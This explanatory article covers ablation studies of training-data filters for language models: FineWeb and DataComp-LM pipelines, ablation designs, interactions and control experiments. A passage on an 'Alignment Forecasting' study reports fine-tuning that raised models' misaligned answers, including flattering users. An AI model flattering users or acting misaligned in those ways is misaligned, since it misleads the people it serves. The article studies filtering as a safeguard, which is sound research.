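# Ablation studies of data filtering for language models: what they isolate and how to read them

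## How training text is filtered and what an ablation compares

Data filtering is the selection of text for training a language model. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training. In this stage, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Most of the text comes from the web. Much of it is navigation menus, spam or gibberish, and some is material developers would rather keep out of a model, such as techniques for making a virus more infectious. A filter is a rule or classifier used to choose which documents, or parts of documents, to keep.

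In an ablation of a data filter, researchers train one model on text that has passed through the filter and another on text that has not. They keep everything else the same and attribute the difference between the models to the filter. The term comes from biology, where it means removing part of an organism. The AI researcher Allen Newell applied it to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Researchers can quickly switch off part of a speech recogniser, but leaving out a data filter means training another model, because filtering happens before training. The computing this takes limits how many comparisons they can run.

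### One page on its way through a pipeline

A pipeline is a series of filters applied one after another. The pool is the text available before the filters under study are applied. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents in unusual detail the pipeline that the company Hugging Face used to build FineWeb, an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens. A page about influenza vaccines, written by a school biology teacher, will serve as an example.

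The developers get the page from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has run since 2007. The archive holds the page's raw HTML and a ready-made text version. Penedo and colleagues judged that the ready-made version kept too much menu text, so they extracted the text from the HTML themselves with trafilatura, an open-source program. The developers then remove adult sites using a list of blocked addresses. A small language classifier scores each page on whether it is in English, and they keep the page if it scores at least 0.65.

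Rule-based filters use features that a program can count. FineWeb drops a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if duplicated lines hold at least 10% of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The teacher's text passes because it is written in paragraphs, but a page of product names would probably fail. These rules remove 10.1%, 12.5% and 3.7% of tokens from a 2019 snapshot when each runs alone, and about 22% when all run together. The separate figures add up to about 26%, so some documents break more than one rule.

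Deduplication removes near-copies, which mirrors and aggregator sites produce in large numbers. FineWeb uses MinHash, which splits each document into overlapping runs of five words, turns the runs into numbers with 112 different hash functions, and records the smallest number from each function. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share *s* of their combined distinct runs that appear in both. The method divides the 112 values into 14 buckets of 8 and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 values match in at least one bucket. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and 5% when *s* is 0.5. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates.

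The order of the stages varies. FineWeb deduplicates between two rounds of filtering rules. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the approach to other languages, reports that deduplication usually comes last because it needs so much computation. It instead deduplicates before applying the filters, so that each filtering experiment shows how the final dataset would perform.

The next step is a quality classifier. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to favour school-level knowledge. They trained a much smaller model to reproduce the scores, ran it over the whole dataset and kept pages that scored 3 or more. In *DataComp-LM*, a testbed for comparing training datasets, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a classifier to tell ordinary web text apart from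 instruction-style answers and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They kept the top-scoring tenth of documents. "Quality" in this literature means similarity to whatever examples the developers picked. The vaccine page would probably do well under either definition.

A page that passes earlier filters may still be removed by a harm filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. Its first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 terms, including "viral evolution" and "inactivated vaccine", that a language model extracted from scientific papers on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and dangerous applications. The strict version of the filter removes any page containing two or more blocked terms, as a biology teacher's page easily might. The two-stage version sends such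 a page to a trained classifier, which reads it in chunks and rejects it if any chunk scores above a set value.

Many developers end pretraining with annealing, a short stage on selected text with a falling learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then annealed on 50 billion, half from fresh web pages and the rest mainly from academic papers, question-and-answer data and Wikipedia. Such a mixture contains a far higher proportion of science than the web at large. A harm filter therefore has to cover the annealing data too, or the model may learn from it what the filter removed from the earlier data.

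### Thresholds, retention and errors

A classifier scores each document, and developers choose a threshold score that determines which documents to keep. The threshold sets the retention rate, the share of the pool that the filter keeps. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a dataset built from FineWeb, lists the dataset sizes that result from two thresholds on the same educational classifier. The table compares these sizes with the token counts that Penedo and colleagues give for earlier stages. The percentages are calculated from those rounded counts.

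| Stage | Tokens left | Share of its input kept |
|---|---|---|
| Language, address and first rule-based filters | 36 trillion | – |
| Deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion | 56% |
| Further rule-based filters (FineWeb) | 15 trillion | 75% |
| Educational score of 2 or more | 5.4 trillion | 36% of FineWeb |
| Educational score of 3 or more | 1.3 trillion | 9% of FineWeb |

Raising the threshold by one point on a five-point scale thus removes three quarters of the remaining text. Harm filters usually remove much less. In the annealing text of O'Brien and colleagues, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding a classifier after the blocklist reduced this to 5.0% at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5. These are shares of documents, while the FineWeb figures are shares of tokens, and the two can differ considerably when long and short documents are removed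 at different rates.

A classifier's precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target, and its recall is the share of target documents that it flags. Lowering a harm filter's threshold flags more documents, which raises recall or leaves it unchanged and usually lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. On labelled scientific documents, their blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%, so about two in five of the documents it flagged were not in the target.

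Precision also depends on what else is in the test set. When O'Brien and colleagues added labelled web pages to theirs, the blocklist's precision fell to 44%, but a lower figure was likely because they had drawn those pages from ones the blocklist had already flagged. When dangerous pages are rare, even an accurate classifier can have low precision. Suppose that 1,000 pages in a pool of a million are dangerous, and a classifier flags 98% of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 980 dangerous pages and 9,990 harmless ones, for a precision of about 9%.

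Both measures are calculated as if the labels were correct. Penedo and colleagues report that their educational classifier reached 82% on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The labels were Llama 3's scores, so the F1 figure measures how closely a small model matches a large one, not whether the large one can identify good teaching material.

### What the comparison holds fixed

Write S for the set of filters that developers apply to a pool, in a fixed order, and Y(S) for the score of a model trained on the text that remains. The effect of adding a filter *f* is then

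Y(S ∪ {*f*}) − Y(S).

A filter's effect depends on S, the set of other filters applied. A rule against repeated lines may greatly improve raw web text but do nothing for text that other filters have already cleaned. Ablation designs, such as leave-one-out, differ in which S they hold fixed.

The difference between two models' scores can be attributed to their data only if nothing else differs. Li and colleagues built their testbed because researchers had been comparing datasets using models with different architectures, training settings and amounts of compute, so it was unclear whether the data had contributed to the better model's results. They fix one training recipe at each of five scales, with models from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Penedo and colleagues likewise train models that are "identical apart from the data they were trained on". They train two models for each version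 of the data and average the scores.

Models in a comparison normally share a token budget, the number of tokens they train on, counting repeats. Filtering shrinks the text, so the removed tokens must be replaced to meet the budget. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models went through slightly more than one epoch (a full pass over the training text). With a larger pool, fresh documents can replace the removed ones. Either way, the ablation measures the effect of replacing the filtered-out text with new or repeated text.

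An "unfiltered" baseline is a model trained without the filters under study, and its text may already have passed through many others. O'Brien and colleagues did not filter their baseline's data for biology, but its web text comes from the dataset of Li and colleagues, whose quality classifier had already discarded most of the documents it scored. Older datasets combine filters for quality with filters for harmful content. C4, a widely used web dataset, drops any page containing a word from a "bad words" list, and Dolma, another, includes filters for toxic text. A toxicity ablation that starts from either dataset measures only the effect of additional filtering.

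### Finding text, changing a model, reducing harm

Reports on filters often conflate three separate questions: whether the filter finds the text it targets, whether removing that text changes the model, and whether the change reduces harm when people use the model. Precision and recall on labelled documents help show whether the filter finds its target, and researchers can measure them without training a language model. An ablation tests whether removing the text changes the model. Harm in use depends on factors that neither method measures, such as who has access to the model, what other information they can get, and whether they retrain it.

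A filter can do well on one question and badly on the next. It could catch nearly every paper on a dangerous technique while the model pieces the same facts together from textbooks that pass. A crude filter could remove half of the biology text and lower a model's score on a weapons-related test, but also make the model less useful to medical students. A model trained without a fact may still work with it well once a user pastes in the relevant article.

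A quality filter can raise a model's scores on school-style tests without making the model any more helpful to the people who use it. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their models only on academic benchmarks, without first training them to follow instructions, and that tests closer to actual use might be more reliable.

### The scores, and how far chance moves them

Y(S) can stand for several kinds of outcome. The most direct is loss on held-out text, meaning text kept out of training. Loss is the average over all tokens of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Lower loss is better. Researchers often report its exponential, perplexity. Loss responds to small changes in the data, but it depends heavily on the choice of held-out text, since a filter that favours encyclopedic prose tends to make a model better at predicting encyclopedias.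 Penedo and colleagues therefore report perplexity by domain, including forums, Wikipedia, academic papers and program code.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. To evaluate filters against toxic text, researchers more often use a harmful output rate. They sample the model's responses to a set of prompts and measure the share that a human or automatic judge marks as harmful. This rate depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model.

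When a harm is too dangerous or too expensive to test directly, researchers use a proxy benchmark, a test that stands in for the capability they are concerned about. The main one for biology, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-way multiple-choice questions on dual-use knowledge that is itself harmless. O'Brien and colleagues state that it does not measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack, which may also require skills such as interpreting images or using software tools.

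Random guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right on average, so a score of 35% is only 10 points above chance. Li and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, which turns 35% into (0.35 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.13. A test on which small models score at chance is useless for quality ablations, because models trained on good and bad data get the same score. Penedo and colleagues kept only benchmarks on which models of the size they trained beat chance, improved steadily during training and varied little from run to run.

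A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. They gave three other models the answer options without the questions, discarded the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, and kept the remaining 868 as a version of the test less vulnerable to such shortcuts.

A test is also a sample of the questions that could be asked. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, and the questions are independent of one another, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 35% correct on 868 questions, that is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 868) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 32% to 38%. The score expected from guessing is well outside this interval. The difference between two models' scores is less certain than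 either score. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points, so a two-point gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model could easily be due to chance. Both models normally answer the same questions, and comparing them question by question usually reduces the uncertainty. The formula doesn't include variation between seeds, the numbers that fix a run's initial weights and data order, although two models trained on identical text with different seeds will also score differently.

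## Ways to arrange the comparison

A developer with *n* filters can combine them in 2ⁿ ways, from using none to using all. Few developers can afford to train a model for every combination, so an ablation design is a choice of which combinations to test. Two studies of the same filter can report different effects simply because they tested different combinations.

In the table, F is the full pipeline, ∅ is the pool with none of the filters applied, and Y is again the score of the resulting model. The counts assume one training run per set, so a second seed doubles them.

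| Design | Effect of filter *i* | Models for *n* filters | Models for 5 filters | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Y(F) − Y(F without *i*) | *n* + 1 | 6 | What would the finished pipeline lose without this filter? |
| Add-one-in | Y(*i*) − Y(∅) | *n* + 1 | 6 | What does this filter do on its own? |
| Cumulative | Y(filters up to and including *i*) − Y(filters before *i*) | *n* + 1 | 6 | Does this filter help, given those already in place? |
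| Factorial | Y(S with *i*) − Y(S), for every set S that lacks *i* | 2ⁿ | 32 | How does this filter's effect depend on the others? |

Leave-one-out suits a developer who has a finished pipeline and wants to know what each filter still contributes. *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (2021), a study of programs that choose training settings, describes leave-one-out as probably the most common form of ablation. Add-one-in is useful for screening candidate filters before the developer has settled on a pipeline. A cumulative ablation follows the pipeline as it grows, with the developer training a model after adding each filter.

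Authors use different names for these arrangements. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, uses "add-one-in" for a cumulative ablation, which adds components one after another. Readers of a results table should therefore check whether each row adds a filter to the baseline or to the row above.

### Two filters, several answers

In an invented example, a model scores 40 when trained on the unfiltered pool, 44 with filter A alone, 43 with filter B alone, and 45 with both.

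Leave-one-out gives A 45 − 43 = 2 points and B 45 − 44 = 1. Add-one-in gives A 44 − 40 = 4 points and B 43 − 40 = 3. A cumulative ablation that starts with A gives 4 points to A and 1 to B, while one that starts with B gives 3 to B and 2 to A. All of these figures are correct, because filter A adds 4 points on raw text but 2 on text that B has already cleaned.

The interaction is the amount by which one filter's effect depends on whether the other is present:

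Y(A and B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(∅) = 45 − 44 − 43 + 40 = −2.

When higher scores are better, a negative interaction means that the filters together gain less than the sum of their separate gains. If the interaction is zero, the effects add up. Statisticians often report half this quantity, which here would be −1, so interactions from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

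The scores of the baseline and the full pipeline aren't enough to determine whether a particular filter helps. *DAGLoop* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, proves that when a method has several components, the sign of the last component's effect is unknown without a score for the version without that component. If A alone had scored 47 in the example, adding B would have lowered the score by 2 points, even though the full pipeline would still have beaten the baseline by 5.

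Leave-one-out tests each filter only with all the others in place, so it cannot measure interactions. Training one more model on the unfiltered pool allows a rough check for them. If the filters' effects were additive, they would sum to the pipeline's total gain. In this example they sum to 3 and the total gain is 5, so the filters must interact. With more than two filters, this check does not show which ones interact, and it can miss interactions of opposite sign because they cancel out. Running both leave-one-out and add-one-in shows which filters have different effects on raw text than in the finished pipeline. For five filters, this takes 12 models.

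### Full and fractional factorials

A factorial ablation measures every interaction, including those among three or more filters, but ten filters would require 1,024 models. A fractional factorial uses a balanced subset of the combinations instead. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used one to compare five changes to the design and training method of a small language model. The same arithmetic applies to data filters. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations, each with two seeds. Each change was present in half of the combinations trained, and its effect was the difference in average loss between the runs with it and the runs without it. Every run contributed to every estimate, which reduces the influence of chance in any single run.

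One of the changes was a gate on the model's attention layers, with other layers made narrower to compensate. Added alone to the baseline, it lowered loss by 0.019 in the one seed Sengupta reports. That is about five times the standard deviation between repeated runs, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Averaged over the 16 combinations, however, the gate raised loss by 0.0018, too little to distinguish from zero. A researcher who ran only an add-one-in study would have recommended the gate, but the factorial average gives no reason to use it.

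Leaving out half the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem called aliasing. In Sengupta's design, the interaction between the gate and the optimiser is mixed with the joint interaction of the other three changes, and running more seeds would not separate them. The selected half also contained no combination with exactly four changes. The model with all five had the lowest loss of those trained, but the experiment could not show whether removing the gate would lower it further. The other half includes the four-change combinations but lacks the model with all five, so a developer who wants leave-one-out results has to do extra runs with either half.

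### Overlapping removals

Overlap between filters is a common source of interactions. Suppose filter A rejects 30% of the documents in the pool, filter B rejects 25%, and 20% fail both. Together the filters remove 30 + 25 − 20 = 35%. Dropping A restores only the 10% that A alone rejects, because B still removes the other 20%. Dropping B restores only 5%. A leave-one-out ablation of A therefore tests the effect of removing only a third of the documents that A rejects.

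Some developers report how far their filters overlap. *Dolma* (2024), which documents a three-trillion-token dataset, compared which documents each pair of filters flagged. The correlations were generally low, and the paper concluded that the filters were not redundant. Deduplication correlated negatively with the Gopher rules, a widely used set of text-quality rules. The rules catch documents such as random strings of characters, which have no near-copies for deduplication to find. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai dataset, found low to moderate correlations between most of the individual Gopher rules.

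When filters are strict, low correlation between them is weak evidence that they remove different documents. If two uncorrelated filters each remove 90% of a pool, 81% of the pool fails both and only 1% passes both. Dropping one filter restores 9% of the pool, a tenth of what that filter would remove if used alone. For a leave-one-out ablation, the useful figure is the share of the pool that only the dropped filter removes. *Mangosteen* comes closer to this by listing the ten combinations of rules that remove the most documents.

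Two filters can interact even when they remove none of the same documents. Suppose that scientific papers and forum posts both describe a dangerous technique, and that filter A removes the papers and filter B removes the posts. A model trained without the papers can still learn the technique from the posts, and vice versa. In invented numbers, the model answers 50% of questions about the technique correctly with no filter, 48% with either filter alone and 30% with both. Add-one-in gives a reduction of 2 points for each filter, so a researcher who screened filters one at a time would probably discard both. Leave-one-out gives a reduction of 18 points for each, although the two filters together reduce accuracy by only 20.

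### When dropping a filter changes nothing

If filter B rejects everything that filter A rejects, dropping A alone has no effect, however bad the text A rejects. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) describes the equivalent problem in statistical regression. When other variables fully determine one variable, leaving it out does not reduce accuracy, and readers may wrongly conclude that the outcome does not depend on it. Two identical filters would each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, and a developer who dropped both on that evidence would lose all of their benefit. It is safer to test filters that may overlap by removing them together as well as separately.

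The score may also not measure what a filter is meant to do. A filter that removes home addresses would probably not change a model's results on science questions. Other filters are meant to save computing. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with rules that need little computing, so that its more demanding steps have less text to process. Removing such a rule might leave the final dataset almost unchanged but greatly increase the computing needed to produce it.

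A filter may also have little effect on one pool and a large effect on another. If a new crawl contains a kind of spam that B misses and A catches, A starts to matter even though neither filter has changed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* warns against generalizing an ablation's results beyond the benchmark it used, or taking them as evidence that the components are independent.

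### Dividing the total gain

In the first invented example, the pipeline gains 5 points over the baseline, but the leave-one-out effects sum to 3 and the add-one-in effects to 7. The difference comes from the interaction of −2. With two filters, the total gain equals the sum of the add-one-in effects plus the interaction, or the sum of the leave-one-out effects minus the interaction. The effects can therefore sum to more or less than the total without any mistake, but this makes percentages misleading. If the leave-one-out effects of A and B are 40% and 20% of the gain, the remaining 40% can't be assigned to either filter alone.

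The effects in a cumulative ablation always sum to the total effect, since each step starts where the previous one ended, but the order of the steps determines how the total is divided among them. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes this point about bank forecasts, where analysts need to explain why two runs produced different figures. One solution is to average each change's effect over all possible orders. This gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in a 1953 paper on dividing the proceeds of cooperation among members of a group.

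In the example there are two orders. A gains 4 points when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, for an average of 3. B gains 3 or 1, for an average of 2. These averages sum to the total gain of 5. In general, filter *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [*k*!(*n* − *k* − 1)! / *n*!] × [Y(S with *i*) − Y(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks *i*, and *k* is the number of filters in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the filters in S come before *i*. With two filters, this equals the average effect from a factorial ablation. With three, the Shapley value gives a third of the weight to the filter's effect on raw text, a third to its effect in the full pipeline, and a sixth to each of the two cases in between. The factorial average gives each of the four cases a quarter.

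Another approach uses the results to choose the order. *Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2021) describes an "ablation path" that tries every remaining change at each step and adopts the best one. For five filters, this requires up to 16 models. In the example, it would start with A, so A would get 4 points and B only 1. When filters overlap, the one that scores slightly higher at the start gets most of the credit, and if the scores are noisy, that lead may be luck.

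Verdinelli and Wasserman criticise the Shapley value for reasons that also apply to filters. It depends on every subset of the components, including many that nobody would use, and computing it exactly requires a result for each one. It also forces contributions to add up even when components interact. They prefer a version of leave-one-out, partly because its result is easy to interpret as the increase in prediction error when a variable is dropped. In the example, A has a Shapley value of 3, but adding or removing it changes the score by 4 or 2, depending on whether B is present. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit in a summary, but the decision to keep A in the finished pipeline should rest on the change of 2 that removing it would cause.

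### What else changes with the filter

Removing one filter changes several properties of the training text at once. In the earlier example, filter A removes 30% of documents and the other filter removes 25%. If the pool holds 100 billion tokens in documents of equal length and the token budget is 130 billion, the full pipeline leaves 65 billion tokens and training takes two epochs. Without A, 75 billion tokens remain and training takes about 1.7 epochs. The model trained without A gets the text that A would have rejected, but it also trains on more distinct text with less repetition.

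The mix of topics can shift as well. *AboutMe* (2024) tested filters on pages where website owners describe themselves. It found that classifiers trained to prefer pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news and media sites, and it suggests that such "quality" filters may partly select for topic. Different classifiers also favour different sites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied the educational classifier of Penedo and colleagues and a classifier based on that of Li and colleagues to the same Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 1,000 web domains that each classifier favoured most, only 368 were on both lists.

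When new documents replace the rejected ones, the result depends on what the new documents contain. Filtering out mediocre forum posts could raise a model's score if textbooks replace them and lower it if advertising does. The same filter can therefore help in one pipeline and hurt in another, even if it removes the same documents from both.

Dropping an early filter can also change how strict a later one is. Suppose a spam filter removes 40 million of 100 million documents, and a quality classifier then keeps the top-scoring 10% of the rest, or 6 million. Without the spam filter, the classifier keeps 10 million. If all the spam scores poorly, the 4 million extra documents are ordinary pages that the classifier previously rejected, so the ablation has tested a looser quality threshold rather than the effect of spam.

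Another selection rule is to take the highest-scoring documents until there are enough tokens, as *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) did. Dropping the spam filter in the example would then change nothing, because the low-scoring spam would never be selected. Researchers can instead fix the classifier's threshold at its value in the full pipeline, which keeps the standard constant but lets the amount of text vary.

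These dependencies also mean that the order of the filters can matter. Deduplication and percentage thresholds depend on which documents reach them, so moving them can change the final dataset. If every filter instead judges each document individually against a fixed standard, the same documents survive in any order. *ShapleyPipe* (2025), a method for building data-preparation pipelines, therefore calculates a separate contribution for each position a step could occupy.

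### Equal budgets and equal pools

Suppose a pool holds 100 billion tokens, a filter keeps 20 billion, and each run has a budget of 50 billion tokens. Runs with the same budget can still draw on different amounts of distinct text. There are at least three ways to set up the comparison.

| Comparison | Filtered run | Unfiltered run |
|---|---|---|
| Same pool, same budget | 20 billion distinct tokens, 2.5 epochs | 50 billion distinct tokens, half an epoch of the pool |
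| Same budget, larger pool for the filter | 50 billion distinct tokens from a pool of 250 billion, one epoch | 50 billion distinct tokens, half an epoch of the original pool |
| Same pool, one epoch each | 20 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |

When both runs use the same pool and computing budget, the result includes any harm from repeating the filtered text. This comparison suits a developer who cannot get more text, such as one working in a language with few speakers. Giving the filter a larger pool removes the repetition and shows which kind of text is better per token. This suits a developer who has far more web text than the computing budget can use. Allowing each run one epoch gives the unfiltered model five times as much training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the text.

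The unfiltered run in the first row uses a random half of the pool, so it trains once on about 10 billion of the 20 billion tokens that the filter accepts. The filtered run trains on all 20 billion two and a half times. This gives it five times as much exposure to accepted text, but 60% of that exposure is repetition, which may bring diminishing returns. A larger budget requires more repetition, especially of the filtered text. At 500 billion tokens, the filtered run would need 25 epochs and the unfiltered run five. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filters on a shared pool and found that training on the unfiltered text could give better results, given a large enough model and enough training steps.

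*Data-Juicer Sandbox* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this trade-off in models that handle images and video as well as text. The researchers train one group of models repeatedly on the small dataset that passes every selected filter. For another group, they gradually add data that passes fewer of the filters, keeping the number of training samples equal. This compares more repetition with looser filtering, which a simple comparison of filtered and unfiltered data does not isolate.

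### Random-removal and topic-matched controls

A random-removal control separates the effect of which text is kept from the effect of how much is kept. With the 100-billion-token pool, researchers would select 20 billion tokens at random and train a third model on them for 2.5 epochs. This model matches the filtered one in number of distinct tokens, repetition and training budget. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 40, the random-removal model 38 and the filtered model 43. Selecting better text then adds 5 points and having less text removes 2, which gives the filter a net gain of 3.

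The control has to remove as much text as the filter does. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for data used in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). From 1,000 chatbot conversations, the filter removed 244 that it judged likely to encourage bad behaviour, such as flattering users. The initial control kept a random 500 conversations, which removed about twice as much data as the filter, so the researchers added another control that deleted 244 at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning increased the share of misaligned answers on multiple-choice questions, in percentage points averaged over 15 kinds of misbehaviour.

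| Model | No filtering | Filter | Random removal of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The last column shows that GPT-4.1 did better after random deletion than after targeted removal, so the choice of conversations cannot explain its improvement. Without that column, the filter would appear to help all three models. Chen, Lee and colleagues report that they cannot explain the reversal in GPT-4.1 and that most of the filter's reductions are too small to matter much in practice. The control may be noisy, since deleting random conversations doubled the figure for the smallest model, which is hard to explain by the amount of data alone. Several random deletions, each with its own training run, would show how much the control varies by chance.

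Other studies have reached clearer results with this control. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared a pretraining filter with random selection from Li and colleagues' dataset. Benchmark accuracy was 4.13 points higher with the filter for a model with 1.34 billion parameters and 3.11 points higher for one with 3.33 billion. *BOW* (2025), which trains models to reason about the next word, found that replacing its filter with random selection lowered average performance by only 0.26 points on one model and 1.08 on another, and concluded that the filter was not the main source of the method's gains.

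A single random control can serve many filters if all the datasets are the same size. Chen, Wang and colleagues sorted their data by the quantity each filter measures and divided it into equal low, middle and high groups. With one random group of the same size, *N* filters require 3*N* + 1 models. Testing the middle group separately can reveal that a moderate value works best, which a comparison of data above and below one threshold could miss.

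A topic-matched control can show whether a filter works by favouring certain subjects. Random removal cannot, because it leaves the average mix of topics unchanged. Wettig and colleagues trained classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. They recorded how much text each quality filter selected from every combination of topic and format, then drew random documents in the same proportions. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the resulting datasets and averaged the scores over nine tests.

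| Training text | Educational classifier of Penedo and colleagues | Classifier of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents from the whole pool | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Random documents in the filter's mix of topics and formats | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Documents chosen by the filter | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Changing the mix alone reproduced 84% of the educational classifier's average gain but only 35% of the other classifier's. Most of the educational classifier's gain in this experiment therefore came from favouring some kinds of page over others, while the other classifier's gain depended more on which documents it chose within each kind. The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the web, since matching topics without formats reproduced only 29% of the educational classifier's gain.

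The value of choosing documents within a topic seems to depend on the mix, so the remaining 0.4 points should not be taken as fixed. Wettig and colleagues also trained models on a different mix, which they had optimised for two of the tests. With that mix, models trained on random documents scored 54.6 and models trained on documents chosen by the educational classifier scored 56.2, a difference of 1.6 points. Differences this small would need repeated runs to confirm.

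Whether a change of topic is a flaw in the comparison depends on the question. A developer choosing between two datasets gets the benefit of the new mix either way, but a researcher who claims that a classifier recognises good writing has to show that it doesn't merely select science pages. A suitable control for a biology harm filter would remove as many biology pages as the filter does, but at random. If the models trained on the filtered and control data did equally badly on questions about dangerous techniques, the general loss of biology text could explain the result, and targeting dangerous pages would have had no measurable extra effect.

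## Ablations of quality filters

Most later ablations of quality filters follow the methods of two 2024 projects, FineWeb and DataComp-LM. Later teams reuse their prompts, classifiers and tests, and usually report results as gains over FineWeb or DCLM-Baseline, the dataset from DataComp-LM.

### FineWeb's tests of rules and deduplication

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters, using 28 billion tokens per run to test individual choices and 350 billion to confirm the main steps. Each score comes from two models that differ in their seed and in the random sample of text they train on.

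C4 is older and much smaller than FineWeb, but models trained on it still scored well on HellaSwag. Penedo and colleagues tested C4's filtering rules on a 2019 snapshot. The rule against lines without closing punctuation gave the largest gain of any single rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. A rule on word length removed 4.3% and a rule on curly brackets 2.8%, each for a small gain. Three other rules removed less than 0.5% each, so the researchers did not test them individually. All the rules except the punctuation rule, applied together, beat the punctuation rule and removed only about 7% of tokens, which testing each rule separately would not have shown. Penedo and colleagues kept that set and later wrote the milder punctuation rule that FineWeb uses.

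Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across about 90 snapshots, working from newest to oldest and removing every document that closely matched one they had already kept. This left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them did hardly better than models trained on the text with all its duplicates. To find out why, the researchers looked at a snapshot from 2013, of which the procedure had kept only 31 billion of 490 billion tokens. They trained one model on the kept text and another on the rejected text, after removing duplicates only within the rejected text. The model trained on the rejected text did better. Pages in an old snapshot survive this procedure if they have no later copy, and the surviving pages contained more advertising, keyword lists and badly formatted text than the rejected ones. Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which kept 20 trillion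 tokens and brought scores level with those of RefinedWeb, a strong web dataset from 2023.

The educational classifier was the last filter and had a large effect on some tests. In runs of 350 billion tokens, it raised MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

### DataComp-LM's comparison of classifiers

Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments. They started from RefinedWeb's rules because RefinedWeb scored highest on their core measure, the rescaled average over 22 tasks. It scored 36.9, while C4, Dolma and RedPajama scored between 34.2 and 35.3. The team then added one model-based method at a time and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens.

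| Method added to RefinedWeb's rules | Core score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| PageRank, which favours pages that others are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Removal of documents with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether a document is helpful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity under a small language model | 29.0 |
| High average confidence of a small language model | 29.2 |
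| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The best-performing filter, fastText, is a very small classifier that uses single words and word pairs. The table doesn't prove that it is the best algorithm, because the filters were also trained on different examples of good text. The small language model behind the perplexity and confidence filters was trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, while the fastText classifier was trained on instruction-style answers and simple explanations on Reddit.

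A second experiment kept fastText and changed its positive examples, using models with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens.

| Positive examples | Share kept | Core score | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-style answers and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
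| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |
| Instruction-style answers and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Instruction-style answers and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

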